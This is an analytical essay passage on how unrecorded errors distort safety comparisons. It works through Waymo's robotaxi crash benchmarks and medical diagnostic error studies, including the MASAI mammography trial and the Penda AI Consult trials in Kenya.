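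## Driving: errors people noticed but did not report

Drivers usually know when they have hit something, so somebody noticed most of the crashes that are missing from police records. This makes the old error rate easier to estimate for driving than for work in which mistakes stay hidden. But companies running driverless taxis have had to record far more of their own crashes than human drivers do, which complicates the comparison.

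From 2021, a federal order required these companies to report almost any physical contact. In one reported incident, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo has reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers face much higher reporting thresholds, and many do not report even crashes that meet them, for instance to avoid a higher insurance premium, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The article, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, summarises the study by Teoh and colleagues.

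The raw counts in that study are misleading. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles on public roads with no driver inside and had 372 reportable incidents, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, counting each vehicle involved, so Waymo appears to crash 1.8 times as often as people. After correcting for the difference in reporting, Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate.

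Waymo corrects the comparison by raising the human count to allow for crashes the police never recorded, while Teoh and colleagues exclude company reports of crashes that a person would not have reported.

### How many crashes the police never record

Waymo's adjustment comes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a report for NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The report estimates that police records are missing 31.9% of injury crashes and 59.7% of crashes that only damage property.

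Waymo's website gives the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The 69.7% is almost certainly a typing error, since Blincoe and colleagues' tables have 59.7%. The error doesn't affect Waymo's injury comparison, but it would affect a comparison of all crashes. Adjusting the human rates in the IIHS study for unreported crashes, using 31.9% for injury crashes and 59.7% for property-damage crashes, raises the total from 4.06 to about 8.2 per million miles, which puts Waymo's 7.4 about 10% lower. With 69.7%, the human rate would be 10.2 and Waymo's 27% lower. The result for minor crashes therefore depends heavily on a number nobody knows well. Waymo (2025) calls this the least trustworthy of its benchmarks.

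The estimates rest largely on a survey from late 2009 and early 2010, when a contractor interviewed about 2,300 households in which the respondent had been in a crash during the previous year. NHTSA's analysts combined the answers with police and health data. The survey recorded respondents' own injuries in detail but not those of other people in the vehicle, so for the 2023 report Blincoe and colleagues multiplied the number of unreported injuries by 1.51. Without that adjustment, the unreported share of injury crashes would be about 24% instead of 32%.

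For property damage, the survey suggested that 36% of damaged vehicles went unreported to the police. Insurers' records contained many more claims than either the survey or the police data would suggest, and Blincoe and colleagues trusted the insurers, which raised the estimate to nearly 60%. This is some evidence that surveys understate how many errors go unreported. The 60% also includes crashes that drivers reported but the police did not file because the damage was below the state's threshold. Thresholds range from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont.

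Unreported crashes are mostly mild. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that police records omit 34% of minor injuries, 27% of moderate ones and 6% of serious ones. They put the share at zero for deaths and the two most severe grades of injury because they assume the police hear of virtually all of them.

### Waymo's figures with and without the adjustment

Waymo's latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars had about 182. People driving the same distance at the benchmark rate of 3.77 would have had about 1,023, a reduction of 841 crashes, or 82%.

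Waymo assumes that police recorded 68% of injury crashes and adjusts its human benchmark for the rest. Without this adjustment, the human rate is 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. With the older estimate that 24% went unreported, the reduction would be 80%. Waymo's downloadable data includes a version without the adjustment.

The break-even recording rate for human drivers is 2.56 ÷ 0.67, or about 380%. Since that is above 100%, underreporting changes the size of the advantage but cannot reverse it.

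Waymo could still be missing injury crashes of its own. To cancel the 82% reduction, it would have to have missed 82% of them (1 − 0.67 ÷ 3.77). Against the lower benchmark of 2.56, it would have to have missed 74%, or about 510 injury crashes.

Waymo seems very unlikely to have left hundreds of injury crashes unreported. The company points out that its cars' sensors detect collisions and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports. Injured people can also report crashes themselves or hire lawyers. Companies do not always report fully, though. In 2024, NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, then a rival robotaxi company, which had failed to fully report a crash involving a pedestrian. The regulator knew about that crash but had an incomplete account of it, a much smaller gap than hundreds of missing injury crashes.

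Waymo has also changed its count in ways that made its record look worse. At first it left out crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity. After outside readers questioned the data in 2024, it began to include them, following the RAVE checklist of recommendations for such comparisons. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the riderless bike then hit a Waymo car. The car had not caused the injury, but a human crash database would have counted it.

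Crashes in which an airbag deploys are a useful check because counts of them depend less on whether people choose to report. Waymo had 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved, compared with 1.61 for human drivers. That is also an 82% reduction, without adjusting for unreported human crashes.

### Removing what a person would not have reported

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the federal order. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. General Motors, for example, had filed its own report of every incident involving Cruise, which it owned. The researchers then removed incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, those that were not really crashes, such as a parking-lot gate coming down on a car, and two whose reports had too little text to judge. The final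 sample contained 736 incidents from all companies.

For each one, the three authors asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The sensors matter because a light knock can break equipment worth more than the damage threshold, or leave the car undriveable. The authors answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on the answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

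They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the sample. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, including 64 with no human driver in the car. Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% range 0.25 to 0.40), a 68% reduction. Counting only the 25 "yes" cases would have made the reduction 88%, so including the "maybe" cases made Waymo's result less favorable.

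The result could be wrong because it depends on three people's judgement of short, often vague and partly redacted descriptions. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes, so its advantage disappears only if 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents that the researchers set aside should have counted.

Teoh and colleagues also checked their answers against the federal data and found signs of police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. Those percentages add up to about 180 incidents with police involvement, compared with the 159 judged reportable. This suggests that their method does not overstate how many automated crashes reach the police, although they conclude that it probably does. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless incidents, about 83 involved the police, or 1.7 per million miles, which is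 still 59% below the human rate. People may also be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi than about a neighbour's car.

The method may overstate or understate Waymo's advantage, depending on how much real drivers report. If they report less than a reasonable person would, the human benchmark is too low and Waymo's true advantage is larger than 68%. IIHS gives reasons to expect underreporting, such as the fear of higher premiums.

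Some of the detailed results are based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did, but that compares two Waymo crashes with more than 96,000 human ones. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes. The 95% range ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later, larger dataset has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

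### Why San Francisco looks different

In San Francisco, the IIHS study found a much smaller gap. Waymo had 1.56 crashes per million miles, 35% lower than the rate of 2.40 for human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 0.31 per million miles, 76% lower than the human rate of 1.27, although Waymo's figure is based on only five crashes.

Incomplete police records probably explain much of this. According to Waymo, California's police data systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. The rates in the study fit that explanation. Human drivers had similar rates of recorded injury crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 1.33 and 1.27 per million miles. But police recorded 3.3 other crashes per million miles in Phoenix and only 1.1 in San Francisco. Arizona's lower damage threshold accounts for part of the difference, but Texas has the same $1,000 threshold as California, and Austin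 still had 2.1.

If San Francisco's records had the same proportion of injury crashes as Austin's, the human rate for all crashes would be about 3.1, and Waymo's would be 50% lower. With Phoenix's proportion, the human rate would be 4.4 and Waymo's 65% lower. So a gap in the old records can halve the advantage in all crashes while barely changing the comparison of injury crashes.

California's records cannot be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles has the same state rules and Waymo's rate there was 71% lower. Geography may also explain part of it. The human figures cover the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the streets where its cars operate, and it puts the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles. That rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes.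 Without the allowance it is about 4.6, still more than three times the figure in the IIHS study.

### Easier roads and company mileage

A gap that wide shows that the result depends heavily on which roads are compared. Robotaxis drive mostly in the dense parts of cities, where passengers want them and where there are more crashes per mile. In October 2024, Waymo began weighting the human benchmark by where its own cars drive, which raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes.

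The adjustment is reasonable, but it enlarges Waymo's advantage, so a sceptic will want to see the result without it. The table compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 with four benchmarks. The third row assumes that the road adjustment still adds 29%. The last row uses the rate from the IIHS study, which covers whole urban areas in 2021–2024 and makes neither adjustment. The reduction in each row is also the share of its own injury crashes that Waymo would need to have missed for its true rate to equal the benchmark.

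| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction | Missed crashes needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's, with both adjustments | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Without the allowance for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% | about 510 |
| Without the road adjustment either | about 2.0 | 66% | about 360 |
| Teoh and colleagues' | 1.49 | 55% | about 220 |

The comparison in the last row is biased against Waymo. Waymo's count includes alleged injuries, while the human benchmark counts only injuries in police records, on roads that are probably easier on average. Waymo's figure is still 55% lower.

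Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. They don't adjust for time of day, because official mileage comes as an annual average. They also don't measure safety in snow, since none of the cities gets much of it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can tell how much of the overall difference comes from slower streets.

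Waymo also supplies its own mileage. The injury comparison would fail for this reason only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports, and the IIHS study only if it had driven less than a third. The two comparisons aren't fully independent, because both use Waymo's mileage and because Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers. But IIHS chose its own human data and judged the crash descriptions itself.

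Official figures for human mileage have problems too. Between 2023 and 2024, estimated mileage fell by 18% in the Phoenix area and rose by 29% in the San Francisco area, while recorded crashes hardly changed in either. As a result, the human crash rate seemed to jump in Phoenix and drop in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, and found that the shifts made little difference to their overall result.

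### Empty cars

Part of Waymo's low injury rate comes from cars driving empty, since a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no occupants who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. The similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats are not the main reason. In the IIHS figures, Waymo's crashes with an actual or possible injury would have risen from 21 to about 29 if the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as the others. That is 0.58 per million miles, still 61% below the human injury rate of 1.49.

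Miles driven without a passenger are another problem. If a robotaxi drives two miles to replace one mile by a private car, a per-mile comparison overstates its safety advantage. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. Its own figures imply a wider margin. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, each human mile would have to be replaced by more than five and a half Waymo miles before injury crashes rose. At the 55% reduction in the table's last row, it would take a little over two. Neither calculation accounts for any extra danger that heavier traffic creates for others.

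### Average drivers and attentive ones

The human benchmarks include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. As Teoh and colleagues note, they therefore measure how people drive on average, not how well a person can drive. Waymo's model of an attentive driver is closer to how well a person can drive, but it doesn't produce a crash rate.

Blincoe and colleagues' national estimates allow a rough test. Of 4.5 million people injured in 2019, about 1.3 million were hurt in crashes involving a distracted driver, 497,000 in crashes involving alcohol, and 498,000 in crashes involving speeding. These groups overlap, but if they didn't, they would account for 51% of injuries. Removing that share from Waymo's benchmark without changing the mileage lowers the human rate from 3.77 to about 1.85. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is then 64% lower, or 47% lower without the allowance for unreported crashes.

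This test is too hard on Waymo in one respect, because it removes crashes in which a drunk driver hits a careful one, and Waymo's cars are still exposed to those. It may be too easy in another, because distraction is hard to detect and probably causes more crashes than the records show. The test makes it plausible that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than a sober, attentive person would, but it doesn't establish that. Which kind of driver a machine should match is a legal and moral question.

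### Too few deaths to compare

Fatal crashes matter most and are the least likely to go unrecorded, but they are rare. In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none over 50 million miles.

Human drivers would average only 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a record of none is unremarkable. The calculation for an empty error log applies here too, with miles in place of cases. By the "rule of three", if *n* million miles pass without a fatal crash, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n* per million miles. For Waymo's 50 million miles, that limit was 0.06, or 2.7 times the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with the same confidence that its rate was below the human one.

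Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, twice that distance. At the rate from the IIHS study, people would have had about six fatal crashes over those miles. If Waymo had no fatal crashes, its upper limit would be three, and if it had one, the limit would be 4.7. Either record would be evidence of a lower rate than people's. If it had two, the limit would be 6.3 and the result would be inconclusive. The comparison therefore depends on one or two crashes, and on whether to count crashes in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

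Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles in its cities for a statistically significant one. It counts deaths in a category for serious injury or worse, where its cars had about three crashes and the benchmark predicts 58. That is strong evidence about severe harm in general but weaker evidence about deaths, since most crashes in the category kill nobody. The category also leaves out any case for which Waymo has not yet obtained the police report.

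Police often misgrade injuries. In the 1980s data that Blincoe and colleagues still use for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 32% of the injuries that officers called incapacitating were minor. Waymo uses police grades for both its own crashes and those of human drivers, so this error should affect both groups alike.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover only situations in which people died, so they cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

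### The 2025 change in reporting

The federal order on crash reporting changed on 16 June 2025. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. They must also report any other crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, they have to report a crash only if it involved a single vehicle or if the automated car struck another vehicle or object, so they no longer have to report a light bump from someone else's car.

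The new threshold is closer to the ones that apply to people, and it should spare researchers much of the sorting that Teoh and colleagues had to do. But companies will record a smaller share of their minor crashes, so a drop in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of better driving. In the IIHS sample, the automated car was the striking vehicle in only 68 of 736 incidents. That share should rise under the new rule even if the cars drive as before, because many of the light crashes in which they were hit will no longer be recorded.

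No database of human drivers' crashes has a rule like this. Waymo therefore stopped comparing its total crash count, which includes crashes with only property damage, with a human benchmark. It expects no effect on its comparisons of injury, airbag and police-reported crashes, because those must all still be reported.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on police reports or the federal order, and they seem to be more complete than police records. For crashes without injury, people in the survey that Blincoe and colleagues used had reported 79% of damaged vehicles to an insurer and 64% to the police.

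Waymo describes two studies, done with the insurer Swiss Re, of claims other people made against its cars. Over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Over 25 million miles, they had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, so newer cars explain little of the advantage.

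In these studies the person who suffered the loss usually decides whether to claim, which makes the recording rates for Waymo and human drivers more alike. The rates may still differ, because people may be readier to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. Liability claims also cover only crashes for which somebody blames the insured driver, so they measure something narrower than all crashes. Waymo took part in the research, but the studies don't need an estimate of how many crashes people hide from the police. Their agreement with the crash data makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage comes from one faulty correction.

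### Other companies

This evidence covers only Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data. The figures combine many versions of Waymo's software and apply only to the cities where it has driven. In Austin, the IIHS study found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, but that rate is based on just two crashes.

One company's safety record doesn't establish another's, as Cruise illustrates. The researchers judged 35% of its reported incidents serious enough that a person might have told the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That alone doesn't mean Cruise's cars were more dangerous, because a company with very few minor bumps would also have a high percentage. Comparing the risk requires the number of miles driven, which is missing. Cruise had at least 29 such crashes in driverless operation in San Francisco in 2023. Its cars would have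 had to drive nearly 11 million driverless miles there that year to match the recorded rate of the city's human drivers. Cruise ended its driverless service that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

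## Medicine: errors hidden because the right answer is uncertain

A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis usually believes it and, unlike a driver who crashes, may never learn it was wrong. A clinician in Nairobi named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant with a heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day". She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with catching the defect, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. She thinks the child would otherwise have gone home, in which case the clinic's records would have shown an ordinary visit.

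### Why wrong diagnoses leave no trace

Most wrong diagnoses stay out of the records because nothing happens to contradict them. Many illnesses clear up even when the diagnosis was wrong. Patients who stay ill may go to another clinic, and the first doctor never learns of the mistake. An autopsy can reveal a mistake after a death, but most people who die don't have one. *Framing diagnostic error* points out that agreement among several clinicians can also hide an error until someone looks back at the case or complains.

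Patients' behaviour can even be misleading evidence of error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same AI tool at Penda Health, a chain of Nairobi clinics. Among patients who received only appropriate medicines, 12.3% went on to seek care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those whose medicines a reviewing doctor judged inappropriate. Counting these departures as errors would have made the better prescribing look worse. Perhaps patients who get the antibiotic they expected are more likely to go home satisfied.

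### A national estimate, taken apart

Because so few diagnostic errors are recorded, researchers have to estimate national totals from other data. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because of a missed or delayed diagnosis.

They picked five dangerous diseases from each of three groups (infections, cancers, and vascular events such as strokes). For each disease, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss, and separately by the share in which a miss leads to serious harm. For example, of about 952,000 strokes a year, doctors miss 17.5%, or 166,000, and 9.8% of all stroke patients suffer serious harm as a result, or 94,000. The 15 diseases together account for 403,000 serious harms.

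The researchers had no miss rates for the remaining diseases in the three groups, so they used the average of the five they had studied, which added 200,000 to the estimate. Earlier clinical studies suggested that the three groups cause 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, so they divided the groups' total of 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000. About half of this final figure therefore comes from diseases whose miss rates they did not have.

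Their plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. Counting vascular events and infections only when they were a hospital patient's main diagnosis lowers the estimate to 549,000, which is below that range. The harm rates rest on five studies containing 1,216 diagnostic errors, 374 of which caused serious harm. The share of colorectal cancers that doctors miss also varies from 8.4% to 47.7%, depending on how long a delay must be to count as an error.

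The method also depends on someone eventually finding the disease. The counts of strokes and infections come from hospital discharges, so they exclude anyone who died at home of an unrecognised infection. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate the effect at under 8%.

They checked the total by adding up separate estimates for hospitals, emergency departments and clinics, which gave 855,000 (range 490,000 to 1,659,000). The two results aren't fully independent, because a review of emergency departments used in the second estimate also supplied miss rates for five of the 15 diseases in the first. Autopsies are a better check, since they don't rely on the treating doctors' opinion. Studies of hospital autopsies imply that misdiagnosis kills between 51,000 and 128,000 inpatients a year, and the disease-based method gives 105,000.

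Emergency physicians criticized the review that put the diagnostic error rate in their departments at 5.7% of visits. Brooks (2023) describes "biting criticism" of its data and methods, and complaints that it blamed emergency staff unfairly. The dispute matters for the national estimate, which takes its miss rate for stroke from that review. Another objection is that reviewers often disagree about which harms were preventable. Newman-Toker and colleagues accept this, and say it is uncertain how much longer the patients would have lived with a correct diagnosis.

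Even if the total is right, it is a poor benchmark for any particular system. The same study gives a miss rate of 11.1% per case of dangerous disease and a serious-harm rate below 0.1% per visit, so a comparison has to use the same unit of exposure for both processes. The study also counts only missed and delayed diagnoses, so false positives would not count against a program, even if it told every patient they had cancer. Rates also vary by setting. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an estimate of 5% for outpatients, while *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%.

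### When doctors define the right answer

To count a system's errors, researchers need a reference standard, the test or judgement that they treat as the right answer. For cancer they can use a biopsy. For many everyday decisions, such as whether a feverish child needs antibiotics, they may have only another doctor's opinion. They will then count any mistake that doctors commonly make as correct, and mark a system that avoids it as wrong.

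In a made-up example, doctors get 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. Program A corrects 80 of those errors, repeats the other 20 and makes 20 new ones. Program B repeats all 100 and makes 50 new ones.

| | Doctors | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True errors | 100 | 40 | 150 |
| Disagreements with the doctors | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Error rate by the doctors' standard | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| True error rate | 10% | 4% | 15% |

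Graded against the doctors' answers, program B looks twice as accurate as program A, although B actually makes almost four times as many errors. No program can beat the doctors on this test, because their own answers count as correct.

In general, let *d* be the doctors' true error rate, *D* the share of cases in which the system disagrees with them, and *c* the share in which it corrects them. For yes-or-no answers:

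system's true error rate = *d* + *D* − 2*c*

The agreement rate gives *D* but not *c*, which could be anything from zero to the smaller of *d* and *D*. If doctors are wrong in 10% of cases and the system agrees with them in 90%, its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It makes fewer errors than the doctors only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. To find out, someone has to check those cases against a better standard than the doctors' opinion, such as a biopsy or what later happened to the patient.

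### Patients who never get the confirming test

A good reference standard helps only if enough patients receive it. Suppose radiologists read scans from 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. They flag 80 of the women with cancer and 400 of those without. Only flagged women get a biopsy, so the 20 missed cancers are among the 9,520 women who don't get one. Counting only the biopsied women would therefore show no missed cancers, a distortion statisticians call verification bias.

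Testing some of the unflagged women can correct it. If a random 10% of them had the confirming test, it would find about two of the 20 cancers, and multiplying by ten would recover the total. But doctors normally test people who have symptoms, not a random sample, so multiplying by ten would exaggerate the number of misses.

The bias also affects programs that developers test on old scans. Suppose a program flags 15 of the 20 cancers that the radiologists missed. Nobody did a biopsy at the time, so unless those cancers were diagnosed later, the developers will count 15 correct warnings as false alarms.

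When people and a program read the same scans, researchers can avoid this by giving the confirming test to everyone flagged by either. As in the ImageNet comparison, the cases that both get wrong still affect the ratio of their errors. If the radiologists find 80 cancers and the program finds 90, the program misses half as many as the radiologists if there were 100 cancers in all, but only 8% fewer if there were 200.

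### Estimating error rates without a right answer

Latent class models are meant to work without a reference standard. They treat each patient's true condition as unknown, or latent, and estimate the combination of disease frequency and error rates that best explains how often several tests agree.

Estimating tests' error rates without knowing who has the disease requires results from enough tests or populations. Two yes-or-no tests sort patients into four groups, which gives three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the frequency of the disease and each test's rates of missed cases and false alarms. Three tests give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns, so all seven can be estimated. Two tests can also be enough if they are used in two populations with different disease rates, which gives six proportions for six unknowns.

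The basic model assumes that, for patients with the same true condition, the tests make their mistakes independently. Capture–recapture relies on much the same assumption, and the assumption fails here for the same reason. Suppose that 20 of 100 cancers show nothing on a scan, and that three radiologists each find 90% of the other 80, independently and without false alarms. The model cannot distinguish the 20 invisible cancers from healthy women, so it estimates 80 cancers and a detection rate of 90%, although each radiologist found only 72% of the 100 cancers.

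Latent class models can correct for independent errors, such as a tired reader overlooking a visible lump, but not for what every reader misses. Adding a program trained on the radiologists' labels would not help much, because it would probably miss the same things they do. More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but with only a few tests, different assumptions about how errors are shared can fit the data equally well and give different error rates.

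### Mammography: waiting for missed cancers to appear

Some of the cancers that breast screening misses are found later as interval cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round, after her scan had seemed clear, so it may have been missed at screening.

The Swedish MASAI trial used this record to compare two ways of reading scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk level. Two radiologists then read each high-risk scan, and one radiologist read each of the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The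 table adds the detection figures that Sánchez gives from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

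The workload of reading scans fell by 44%. The trial didn't need an old error log because it measured the old process alongside the new one. Interval cancers are found through symptoms and ordinary medical care in both groups, so the recording rates should be about equal and cancel out in the comparison. The control group's 73.8% is also close to the figure for German screening, where two radiologists read each scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that those programmes detected about 70% to 72% of cancers.

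The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This is good evidence against a large increase in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish a decrease.

Some interval cancers grow so fast that there was nothing to see at the time of the scan, so they aren't misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists who looked again at the scans of 119 Swiss interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 31%. The line between cancers that were visible and those that weren't isn't sharp. In a similar review of 429 Swedish cases, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind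 and colleagues (2021) used a middle category of "minimal signs".

If the Swiss share holds in MASAI, about 0.55 of the control group's 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women were visible misses and 1.21 were not. If the AI group had the same 1.21, it had 0.34 visible misses, or 38% fewer. At the upper end of the range, where interval cancers are 18% more common with AI, visible misses would be 58% more common. Because the total includes unavoidable cancers, a 20% margin on it allows a larger percentage increase in visible misses.

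The interval cancer rate also doesn't measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of those would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the interval cancer rate should also have fallen by about 1.4, but it fell by 0.2. The rest would have surfaced later or not at all, and the trial data can't yet show how many belong in each group. Every extra cancer found also raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helped the woman. If the AI group had the same interval cancer rate but the control group's detection rate, its sensitivity would have been 76%, so only about a third of the improvement in sensitivity comes from fewer interval cancers.

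In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the extra cancers suggest real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A harmless, slow-growing cancer could also fit that description. Better evidence against overdiagnosis is that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless. Later screening rounds should help settle the matter, because if the AI merely found cancers sooner, the AI group should have fewer left to find. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of future rounds would show the long-term benefits and risks. Sánchez notes that none of the three published analyses used breast cancer deaths as an endpoint.

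### Kenya: fewer errors on paper

Most primary care decisions have no equivalent of an interval cancer to reveal errors, so studies of language models there have relied on doctors' judgement. The Penda tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background as a clinician types notes. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Most users are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

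In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues then had 108 doctors review the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The reviewers did not know the study's purpose or which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

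The human error rate in this comparison comes entirely from reviewers reading the notes, and it is very high. The published reductions imply that they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. At those rates, roughly 20,000 visits during the study would have had a treatment error, while Penda's own incident system received 12 safety reports. Incident reports are meant for harm and near misses, not every poor decision, but they would still have been useless as a benchmark.

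Reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on the same kind of scale that MIT used, where 0 is chance. Reviewers who catch 75% of real errors and wrongly flag 25% of sound visits would agree about that well. If the share of visits with errors truly fell from 63% to 49%, those reviewers would report about the same fall that the study found, from 57% to 49%. So the disagreement may be hiding part of a real benefit, as long as the reviewers' mistakes affect both groups equally.

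There is some reason to doubt that the lower error rate reflects better care. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote notes of 600 characters, against 490 for those without it. If a clinician does an examination but doesn't write it down, a reviewer may count that as an error, so longer notes can lower the error rate without any change in care. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where writing more would help most.

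Korom and colleagues also had AI models grade the visits. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a bigger improvement than the doctors found. But clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model before GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded them, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain the larger effect. Graders can favour those similar to them, whether the graders are AI models or doctors.

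The patients' own reports showed less benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients for this follow-up.

In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of nearly the same tool. The trial examined patient outcomes more closely, enrolling 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days and lost touch with only 90. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing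 which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. The notes improved again, with 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

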